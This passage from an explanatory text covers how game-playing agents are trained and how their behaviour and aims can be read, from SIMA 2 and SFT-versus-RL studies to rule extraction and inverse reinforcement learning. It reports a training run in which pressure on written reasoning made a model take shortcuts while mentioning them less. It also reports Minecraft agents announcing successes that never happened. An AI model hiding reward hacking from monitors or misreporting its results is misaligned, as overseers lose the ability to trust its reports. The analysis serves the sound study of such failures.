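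Abramson and colleagues also tested whether repeating the process would keep improving an agent. They chose requests to build a tower, for which people came up with many variants. The cloned agent attempted towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked them, and the researchers trained a reward model and a new agent. The new agent then produced another 66,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training with the additional marks. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people on the tower test.

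The cloned agent may rarely have built a tall tower, so the reward model could learn little from its episodes about how tall towers go wrong. The second round could provide those examples. As in Pong, the agent outperformed people without anyone giving it a better demonstration.

Marks also have weaknesses. Raters tend to judge what has just happened, a short-sightedness the researchers warn about. Suppose the only free space for a cup is under a stack of books. If raters have often marked moving unrelated objects as a mistake, the agent may refuse to move the books, even though the setter would be happy with the final result. Each mark also counts the same, whether the agent has brushed against a toy or ruined the task.

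### SIMA 1 and SIMA 2

The Playhouse is a single environment that its researchers built. SIMA 1, a 2024 agent from DeepMind, followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", across research environments and commercial games. It saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, as a player would. But it learned language from scratch using the instructions attached to its gameplay recordings, so it understood only the words in those instructions, and it couldn't reply.

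*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, December 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Most of its training data again came from people playing games. Some players acted freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a setter giving instructions to a solver, as in the Playhouse. The paired sessions show better how instructions lead to actions, because the instruction comes first. A description written afterwards might mention a tree that the player cut down only because it was in the way.

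Recordings of play contain no reasoning and little conversation, so the researchers added *bridge data*. They selected a fairly small number of good recordings and had a larger Gemini model write thoughts and remarks to fit what was on the screen and what the player did next. The agent learned from these examples to write a thought, say something to the user and press keys in one stream of output. The larger model could already see the player's actions when it wrote the thoughts, so the examples do not record why the player acted. It is a separate question whether the agent's own stated reasons explain its actions. The bridge data also included moments of doing nothing, which taught the agent to stand still after finishing a task.

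The researchers then trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on practice tasks, each consisting of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. People suggested most of the tasks after exploring the game from the saved state, and the researchers removed those that a person could not finish in time. Programmed rewards like these had worked poorly for the Playhouse agents, but SIMA 2 had the advantage of much more varied tasks and a model, Gemini, that already understood most ways of phrasing a request.

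SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games both had trained on, and nearly as often as people working under the same time limits. It was weakest at combat and gathering resources. The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate the effect of any single stage of training, because SIMA 2 also started from a much more capable model. However, without training on gameplay, the small version of Gemini on which SIMA 2 is built succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of tasks, and a larger version at only 7.0 per cent.

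The researchers also tested both agents in two games they had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. People who had never played the games found the tasks hard, succeeding about 19 per cent of the time on a sample from Minecraft and 32 per cent on a sample from ASKA.

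Learning to play cost the model some of its other abilities. The table shows the change in its scores relative to the original Gemini model:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls the drops in the model's scores minor, but losing a quarter of the mathematics score is a large drop. Most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model copies examples, even though the researchers had mixed Gemini's original training data with the gameplay to prevent this. Reinforcement learning then recovered part of the mathematics score and slightly lowered the other two.

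### A model that sets tasks and scores them

In a further experiment, SIMA 2 continued to learn in ASKA without new human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Human approval affected this training only indirectly, through the scoring instructions, which the researchers had adjusted until the scores agreed with human choices between pairs of recordings.

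SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed all of them. Its average score also overtook that of experienced players. But Gemini supplied both these scores and the training signal, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini's scoring instructions rewarded. A second run, in which the task-setting model focused on skills needed to advance in the game, provides better evidence. When the researchers then gave the agent step-by-step instructions, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, a result determined by the game rather than by Gemini.

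The researchers repeated the experiment in realistic scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved through them. Practice in city scenes improved the agent's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

### Results since SIMA 2

General models have improved quickly at games since then. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 150 tasks derived from the missions of Grand Theft Auto V, most of them in a rebuilt 3D world. None of the models had extra training for the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 70.9 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent for people. The tasks differ from SIMA 2's, so we can't compare the percentages directly. But the SIMA Team's conclusion that general training does not produce competent players no longer holds for the strongest models.

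The test also paused the game while the models chose an action. Without the pauses, GPT-6.1 Sol, a related model, fell from 62.1 to 39.8 per cent on the 3D tasks. It still found its way on foot every time, but it never followed or intercepted a moving target. The SIMA Team had chosen a small version of Gemini for this reason, accepting weaker reasoning for greater speed.

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, without any demonstrations of the tasks. The model practised walking to a destination in 50 generated environments. A success scored 1, and a failure scored up to 0.3 depending on how much of the distance the model had covered. Attempts of more than 100 rounds lost 0.1. A model that gave up after covering 60 per cent of the distance would get 0.18. This partial credit lets the model learn even from a group of attempts that all fail, if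 some get further than others.

The training raised success on new walking tasks from 54.2 to 72.9 per cent. It also helped with climbing and swimming, and success on 100 tasks in the real game rose from 15 to 23 per cent. Driving did not improve, and shooting fell from 73.6 to 68.1 per cent. The model had never trained on demonstrations of these tasks, but its general training already let it complete about half the walking tasks, so reinforcement learning had many successes to reward.

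Other recent work keeps the usual order. The game agent in *Player-1* (2026) starts with supervised training, then practises in artificial games, and also improves in games outside the practice set. *Apprentice* (2026) uses hand-written programs both to demonstrate a game and to judge the agent's individual steps. For agents that operate ordinary computer software, *CUA-Gym* (2026) compares three training runs that started from the same model, already trained on demonstrations, and used about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 checkable tasks. The runs with more tasks performed better throughout.

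### Copying and trial and error in language models

Researchers can compare the two stages more carefully in language models, where training runs are cheaper and many answers are easy to check. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning is closely related to behavioural cloning, with the question and the text so far as the observation and the next piece of text as the action. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their rewards. The rewards in the comparisons below come from checking the answer to a problem, so the results are better evidence about trial and error in general than about human approval.

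Chu and colleagues summed up their findings in the title of a 2025 paper as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. According to the survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Chu and colleagues found that continued fine-tuning steadily lowered performance on unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes a more modest role for reinforcement learning. In its arithmetic experiments, fine-tuning damaged the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and the main effect of reinforcement learning was to restore that ability.

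Hou and colleagues argue that such comparisons had been unfair to copying. They trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem worked about as well for mathematics, but less well for the other tasks. However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, nearly matched its results. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to equal the total number of attempts, made fine-tuning work as well as reinforcement learning. The wrong answers may have helped because they often contain correct steps.

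The researchers suggest that larger collections work better because they include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. Fine-tuning on a mixture of answers from two models even did better than reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of those answers came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can gain the benefits of trial and error by copying another model that has already done it.

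### What reinforcement learning selects and improves

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled exactly which methods a model saw in its demonstrations. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 11, so 5 + 8 = 2, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned. In some problems the model has to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number, and in others it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

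The demonstrations used two methods. Forward reasoning carries out the operations in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from last to first. Suppose that, in arithmetic modulo 11, an unknown number becomes 8 after adding 8 and multiplying by 4. Backward reasoning first undoes the multiplication, giving 2 (because 2 × 4 = 8), and then subtracts 8, giving −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Forward reasoning carries x through both operations and then solves an equation. Either method can solve any of the problems, but each is much easier to use on one kind.

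The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on forward reasoning only, backward reasoning only, or a random mixture. The demonstrations had two to five operations. Reinforcement learning then used either problems of the same length or longer ones, with six to nine operations. The table shows the percentage of longer problems each model solved:

| Demonstrations | After fine-tuning | After practice on short problems | After practice on long problems |
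|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Mixture | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model trained on the mixture began by choosing a method more or less at random. It learned which method suits which problem within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning. The forward-only model never discovered backward reasoning, and its success rate at finding the starting number stayed at about 11 per cent however long it was trained.

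Reinforcement learning also made the model better at carrying out a method it already had. The backward-only model's success at finding the starting number in longer problems rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent. The improvement required practice on longer problems, and practice on short ones made both single-method models slightly worse.

If agents in virtual worlds learn similarly, demonstrations determine which ways of doing a task an agent has available, and reward determines which it uses and how well. The Playhouse results fit this description. Human solvers vary in how they build a tower, and an agent could overtake them by consistently choosing the better ways and executing them more accurately, without inventing any of its own. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a small model on one artificial kind of problem, and they note other work in which long training on difficult problems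 appears to produce new abilities. Evidence about combining skills also conflicts. Their model learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if its demonstrations had included chains of two, while another group found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately.

### How much to copy before practising

*Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an openly available language model, calls the supervised stage "the floor RL builds on". But Yu and colleagues report that, in models that handle both images and text, copying demonstrations before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the original model is weak and can do harm when it is already strong. Several groups have tried to improve on the two-stage procedure by blending the two kinds of training. Some of their reported gains came from bugs in the training software, however,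 and once Limozin and colleagues corrected these in 2026, the two-stage procedure did best.

The survey also describes evidence that models taken from early in fine-tuning are better starting points for reinforcement learning, even though they may perform worse at first. Suppose one model always solves 60 per cent of its problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30 per cent of the time. The first scores twice as high on a single attempt. With eight attempts per problem, though, the first still solves 60 per cent at least once, while the second solves 94 per cent. Reinforcement learning can't teach the first model anything about the problems it always fails. One proposal in the survey is therefore to choose the starting model by how many problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

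## How trained behaviour is organised and described

In a behaviour tree for fetching a cup, a programmer writes one branch for getting hold of a cup and another for walking to the speaker. A trained policy outputs a stream of key presses with no markers between activities. People who watch the agent still describe it as looking for a cup and then bringing it over. That description may match real divisions in the agent, or it may only be a convenient way to talk about it.

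### Skills, options and motifs

A *skill* is the ability to bring about some result from a range of starting situations. Anyone can test an agent's skill at fetching cups by moving the cups and the furniture and counting how often it succeeds. The test doesn't show how the agent fetches them.

An *option* is a sub-policy with start and stop conditions, an idea that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. It has three parts:

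option = (I, π, β)

An option consists of I, the set of situations in which it can start; π, the policy that chooses actions while it runs; and β(s), the probability that it stops in situation s. For "walk to the cup", I could include every situation with a cup in view, and β could be 1 when the cup is within reach or out of sight and 0 otherwise. A higher-level policy chooses among options instead of key presses. At 15 actions a second, a two-minute episode requires choosing 1,800 actions, but fetching a cup might require choosing only six options.

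A *behavioural motif* is a pattern of movement that recurs in recordings of an agent. It may achieve nothing, like a habit of turning on the spot before setting off.

An agent can have a skill without having a matching option. If one network computes every key press, it may have no part that switches on when fetching starts and off when it ends. Motifs depend partly on the observer. A program told to sort an agent's movements into ten groups will return ten groups even if the movements blend into one another. Structure that is really in the behaviour should reappear in new recordings and under other sorting methods. Finding structure in the network requires looking inside it, unless the designers built the structure in.

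In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses among low-level policies that each handle one sub-task. The approach began as a way to improve performance, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), and only 12 of the 20 hierarchical methods listed there focus on making the policy understandable. Some of those 12 label the parts in ordinary language. Without labels, an operator could see that low-level policy 7 was running but would have to watch the agent to find out what that policy does.

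### Watching agents as if they were animals

Biologists have long had to describe behaviour that nobody programmed, and some researchers now apply their methods to trained agents. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2020), Josh Merel and colleagues trained a network to control a simulated rat's body in four tasks, including jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze and tapping a ball twice with the right delay between taps. They recorded the network's activity alongside the movements, as neuroscientists do with live rats. Some of the activity reflected the strategy for a particular task, and some reflected the movement itself, regardless of the task. This gives some support for describing running in the maze and running towards a gap as the same behaviour.

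In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a virtual rodent to reproduce the recorded movements of real rats, then compared its network's activity with recordings from two movement-related regions of the rats' brains. The network's activity predicted the brain activity better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. The researchers' explanation is that the network has to compute the forces that will produce a desired movement, and that these brain regions may do the same. The result is a reason not to rely on movement alone, since even a detailed description of the movements left out something that the network's activity contained. It doesn't show that rats learn the way the network did.

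Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a longer activity, the search for food. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. The agent usually sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The cows that provide food appear at fixed places and become scarce when the agent eats them, so it has to move on and return later. The reward at each step is

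r = 0.1 × (1 + h + f + d + e)

where h, f, d and e stand for health, food, drink and energy. Each is +1 if the agent has more than half the maximum and −1 if it has less. An agent with plenty of everything earns 0.5 per step, and one that is hungry but otherwise well earns 0.3. The formula has no term for exploring or for remembering where the cows were.

The trained agents foraged in phases. In a new arena they first walked in widening loops around the starting point, which the researchers compare to the search paths of ants and bees. They then began going straight back to patches where they had found food, much as mice do once they have learned a maze. To find out how the agents chose between those patches, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the choice 50 steps before each meal from the history of each patch. The agents favoured patches with more cows and patches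 they had visited recently, and avoided patches where they had met predators. Being near water made no difference.

The researchers chose the variables in that model. An agent that avoids places where it has lost health would behave much like one that avoids places where it has met predators, and the fitted model could describe either. Telling them apart would require an experiment, such as one with predators that chase the agent but do no harm.

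The agents' behaviour also differed in ways that their rewards only partly reflected. Early in training, the agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds of training, they abruptly began to travel further, make tools more often and balance food against water. In another test, some agents could see only what was in front of them. Their final scores were similar to those of the other agents, but they often searched small areas more densely.

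Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents remember and plan, although their designers gave them no model of the world to plan with. The evidence for memory is good, because the agents performed much worse when the researchers replaced the network with one that could carry nothing over from earlier steps. To test for planning, the researchers used a probe, a small model trained to estimate a given fact from a network's internal activity. It estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

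That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a record of where the agent is now already helps to predict where it will be. An agent close to the eastern wall, for example, can hardly be further east 50 steps later. The network was also trained to predict the agent's position, with the true position as the right answer. Without this objective, the probe did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced a record of position that the probe could read. The agents also did worse without it in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that a record of position was useful in the large ones.

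### Restating a policy as rules

A set of logical rules makes a definite prediction in each situation it covers, so it is easier to prove wrong than a description of a tendency, such as "it prefers places with more cows". Saulières distinguishes two kinds of readable policy. Some are readable from the start because training produces rules or a decision tree directly. Others are *surrogates*, which imitate an unreadable policy. Training a surrogate is a kind of behavioural cloning with the trained agent as the demonstrator.

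Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extracted such rules from several agents, including two robots in a simulated warehouse. The robots have to find whichever shelves are wanted and carry them to a delivery point, and each can see three squares in every direction. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a vocabulary. In the warehouse it covers what the robot is carrying and the direction and distance of any wanted shelf, other robot or delivery point in view.
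2. They turn each recorded moment into an example, consisting of the facts that held, the action the robot took and the actions it did not take.
3. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that would give the action taken and none of the others.

Two of the resulting rules, in plain words, are:

```
forward  if  carrying nothing
         and a wanted shelf is at most 1 square north
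right    if  carrying a wanted shelf
         and a delivery point is at least 1 square east
```

These rules look sensible. In another rule, a robot with a wanted shelf goes forward if the other robot is anywhere in view to the east. That could be a real habit of the robot or an accident of the recordings, and we can't tell which from the rule alone.

To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues use the *activation rate*. For each action, this is

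times the agent took the action and the rules gave it / times the agent took the action

For the warehouse robots, the share of actions that the rules gave correctly rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. So even the final rules fail to give the robot's action in most cases, however sensible they look. They were most accurate for loading a shelf and less accurate for movement. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of making the same move, since three left turns equal one right turn. The limited vocabulary may be another cause. It has no term for the direction the robot is facing, so if "north" means north on the map, no rule can specify when going forward would take the robot towards the shelf. The creature in *Black & White* had the same problem with any attribute its designers had left out.

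A similar problem appeared with a simulated car at a road junction. The rules captured speeding up and slowing down well but were poor at capturing when the car kept its speed. Keeping a high speed on a clear road and creeping forward in traffic count as the same action in the program, though a person would hardly call them the same behaviour.

The activation rate can also overstate how well the rules describe the agent's behaviour, because it counts only the moments when the agent took the action. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, of which 400 are forward, and the rules give "forward" for 120 of those 400. The rate is 30 per cent. If the rules also give "forward" for 500 of the other 600 moves, the rate is still 30 per cent, even though the robot went forward in only 19 per cent of the cases where the rules gave "forward" (120 of 620). A single rule that always gives "forward" would have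 a rate of 100 per cent for that action. ILASP takes the rejected actions into account when it searches for rules, but the activation rate doesn't. A fair test needs both percentages, and a harder test would let the rules control the robots and count the deliveries.

Veronese and colleagues also randomly swapped values within the rules, such as "carrying a wanted shelf" for "carrying an unwanted one", and measured the activation rate again. If a rule fits just as well after the swap, the original value contributed nothing. Swapping what the robot carried or where the wanted shelves were worsened the fit most, and swapping the other robot's position worsened it least, which is a reason to distrust the odd rule about a robot to the east. In a second check, they tried the rules on recordings from larger warehouses and from ones with fewer wanted shelves. The fit generally got worse, especially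 in the larger warehouses, but the rules for loading still fit fairly well.

The same study shows how far a description can vary while the behaviour stays the same. The researchers compared the rules for the two warehouse robots in two ways, both using the formula

distance = 1 − (items in both sets) / (items in either set)

One comparison measures the distance between the conditions written in two robots' rules, and the other measures the distance between the actions those rules give in a particular situation. If one robot's rules allow "forward" or "left" in that situation and the other's allow only "forward", they share one of two actions, so the second distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. During training, the wording of the robots' rules did not become much more alike, but the rules' prescriptions became more similar for most actions. Someone who read the two sets of rules side by side could easily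 conclude that the robots were following different strategies.

### The agent's own account

An agent built on a language model can describe its own behaviour. SIMA 2, for example, writes a thought before it presses any keys. But its training examples paired players' actions with reasons written afterwards, so it learned which reasons usually go with which actions. Suppose it writes that it needs wood and then walks to a tree. The thought may have led to the walk, or the sight of the tree may have prompted both. In either case, the thought helps an observer predict the walk. To find out whether the thought caused the walk, researchers would have to change the thought and see whether the agent still went to the tree.

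Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The analysis tracked signs that the model was taking shortcuts and how often it mentioned them. A shortcut earns the reward without doing the task as intended, as when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

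Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the second figure is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the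 decline in mentions.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones. But the mechanism is familiar from the earlier cases. Once training acts on what a model writes, it shapes the writing like any other behaviour, and leaving out a word is often easier than solving the task properly. Even in this run, most shortcuts were still mentioned at the end. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a shortcut, but failing to mention one is poor evidence that the model took none.

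### Agents that write their own programs

A trained agent can also act by writing code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that had to defeat the Ender Dragon, which counts as finishing the game. Their instructions included one paragraph about the objective and no advice on strategy. Each agent controlled its player by writing and running short JavaScript programs and reading the text they returned, such as the player's position or an error message. The programs used Mineflayer, an existing library with commands for basic actions like digging and attacking. The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

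These programs can be read much like a behaviour tree. To enter the dragon's world, the players had to find an underground portal. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards it when thrown, so an agent known as janesick threw two from different places and wrote a program to calculate where their paths crossed:

(x₁, z₁) + t₁(u₁, w₁) = (x₂, z₂) + t₂(u₂, w₂)

Here (x, z) is the position of each throw, (u, w) is the direction of flight and t is the distance along it. The first throw was from (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The program calculated that the lines crossed about 1,280 metres along that path, at (432, −1376), and the portal was 43 metres from there. Anyone can find out why the players went to that spot by checking the arithmetic in the program, without a probe or a fitted model.

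The code also contains explicit divisions, so an observer doesn't have to guess at them. The agents kept 42 helper functions for repeated use, including one for timed walking and a background loop that kept a player afloat in water. More than half of the programs (1,519) contain a counter that made leftover code stop itself. The helper functions are close to options, since each has a definite way of starting and many have a definite way of stopping.

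Sometimes a false report can be traced to the code. One agent, auratian, announced a success that had not happened, and two minutes later it traced the message to "an unguarded script branch", meaning that its program had sent the announcement without checking the result. In another case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

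Agents' notes can explain behaviour that looks puzzling from their movements alone. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players jumped to their deaths within six minutes. The agents wrote in their notes that leaving the dragon's world was a way to reset the dragon when it got stuck. From the recordings alone, the deaths might have looked like four accidents. The stated reason fits the timing of the jumps and the way the game works, since the game unloads that world when nobody is in it and players who die return to their beds elsewhere.

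Other parts of the behaviour are not in the programs. When a program moves a player somewhere, a plugin that people wrote plans the route. Mineflayer also supplies the exact positions of blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, so the programs don't need code to recognise them on a screen, whereas SIMA 2 has to do so. The programs are readable partly because existing software, which was already readable, handles these tasks.

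No single program sets out the division of labour among the four agents. One gathered food and later destroyed six of the ten crystals that protect the dragon, while another made tools and located the portal. All four ran on the same model with the same general instructions, so their roles cannot come from differences in weights and must have developed from their messages and from what happened to each player. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so it is unclear whether a second team would settle into similar roles.

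Above all, a program does not show why the model wrote it. Each player had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time, and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. 22 per cent of programs failed, and the error messages show what went wrong in the code but not what led the model to make the mistake. The agents wrote out some of their thinking, about 4 million tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word), but this is again their own account, with the weaknesses already described.

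The largest gap came in the fight with the dragon. The players opened the portal after 13 hours, but auratian didn't point out until about hour 21 that the crystals kept healing the dragon to full health. The team then destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and the healing crystals appear in any ordinary guide to the fight. The programs show when the agents began to act on this fact, but not whether the model lacked it during those eight hours or had it and failed to use it.

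## What behaviour alone shows about aims and knowledge

An agent that brings a cup whenever somebody asks for one seems to know where cups are and to have the goal of delivering them. The conclusion about knowledge rests on an argument like this:

1. The agent succeeds at many different tasks in its world.
2. An agent can succeed at so many tasks only if it has a model of that world.
3. Therefore it has one.

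The argument about aims has the same shape:

1. The agent's choices lead to the same result from many different starting points.
2. An agent can choose so consistently only if that result is its goal.
3. Therefore it has that goal.

Anyone can check step 1 by watching the agent, and step 3 follows if step 2 is true. The difficulty is in step 2, and researchers have turned versions of it into theorems.

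### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that collects a given reward. It takes the policy as given and looks for a reward that would make that policy the best one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this and warned that many different rewards fit any given behaviour.

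A world with two states is enough to see why. A cup is either on a shelf or beside the speaker, and at each step the agent can move it to the other place or leave it. We see the agent move the cup whenever it is on the shelf and leave it whenever it is beside the speaker. Suppose the agent receives x for each step that starts with the cup on the shelf and y for each step that starts with it beside the speaker. The returns under this policy are

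V(speaker) = y + γy + γ²y + … = y/(1 − γ)

V(shelf) = x + γy/(1 − γ)

The difference between them is y − x, so the policy is optimal whenever y is at least as large as x. This holds if x is 0 and y is 1 or 100. It also holds if x is −1 and y is 0, although the agent then gains nothing from having the cup beside the speaker and only avoids the penalty for having it on the shelf. It holds even if both are 0, because every policy is optimal when nothing affects the reward.

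Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes only the units. The first three pairs above differ only in these ways. The all-zero reward is different. It permits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it, but it also gives no reason to expect the policy we saw rather than the other three fixed policies in this world. Ng and Russell suggest choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

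In a larger world, the ambiguity can extend beyond units. Suppose the cup can also be on the floor, and the rewards are 0 for the shelf, 1 for the speaker and an unknown z between 0 and 1 for the floor. An agent that can always reach the speaker will do so whether z is 0.1 or 0.9. To find z, we could build a room where the agent has to choose once between putting the cup on the floor and throwing it towards the speaker. The throw succeeds with probability p and otherwise lands the cup back on the shelf. An optimal agent throws if p is greater than z. If p is 0.5, its choice halves the range of possible values, and the next room can use 0.25 or 0.75. After ten rooms we know z to within 0.001. Amin and Singh prove that, if the experimenter can choose any environment, a small number of them is enough to recover the whole reward up to its units.

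### Rewards that fit in every environment

Amin and Singh assume that each state has a fixed reward. If the reward can also depend on how the state changes, a further ambiguity appears. It comes from *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, analysed as a way for designers to give an agent extra hints without changing which policy is best:

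R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ assigns each state a number that the designer chooses. The added terms cancel over an episode, like the Playhouse agents' changes in utility, and the factor γ makes this exact even with discounting. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for every step that ends with the cup beside the speaker. Let Φ be 0 for the shelf and 10 for the speaker:

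| Where the cup goes | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf to speaker | 1 | 10 |
| Stays beside the speaker | 1 | 0 |
| Stays on the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker to shelf | 0 | −10 |

The original reward function rewards the agent for having the cup in place, while the shaped one rewards it for delivering the cup and penalises it for taking the cup away. In ordinary language these are different aims, but they lead to the same best policy in every environment with this discount rate, so building more rooms would not show which aim the agent has.

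The Playhouse reward, U(t + 1) − U(t) with γ = 0.96, is a real example. We can rewrite it as

0.04 × U(t + 1) + [0.96 × U(t + 1) − U(t)]

The part in square brackets is shaping, so an agent that aims to improve its utility behaves just like one that receives a small reward at every step based on how high its utility is.

An agent's mistakes can help narrow down which reward it is pursuing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares a perfect agent with one that usually chooses better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. The perfect agent's choices show only which actions are best. How often the other agent makes each mistake also shows how much better those actions are. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which it would choose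 every action equally often, but still leaves shaping undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why by counting unknowns. With two states and two actions, there are four rewards to find, one for each action in each state, but the policy supplies only two numbers, the probability of moving the cup in each state. The two remaining unknowns correspond to the potentials of the two states.

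Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices deal with this by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a classic study of when to replace bus engines, in which that action is replacing the engine and the economist takes its cost as given. For the cup agent, we might assume that not moving the cup earns 0. The calculation would then return the shaped reward in the table, even if the agent had trained on the original reward.

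Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, though it may never recover that reward. Skalse and colleagues likewise find most of the ambiguity harmless if the agent will act in the environment where the observer watched the expert.

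Using an inferred reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose a throw lands beside the speaker half the time and on the floor half the time. A reward of 1 for reaching the speaker and 0 for hitting the floor averages 0.5, and so does the reverse, so we can't tell from the agent's choice to throw which reward is right. In a room where every throw hits the floor, the first reward gives 0 and the second gives 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, the inferred reward can take any value for actions whose effects have changed. But if a noisy agent's reward depends only on the state and the action, Cao and colleagues show that watching the agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, determines the reward up to a constant.

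### Separating aims from errors

All these results assume that we know how the agent gets from its reward to its behaviour, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R combined with a planner p, which is any rule for turning a reward into a policy π:

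p(R) = π

At least four such pairs fit the cup agent:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Having the cup beside the speaker is good | Chooses the best action |
| Having the cup beside the speaker is bad | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing matters | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward |
| Each observed action is good in itself | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

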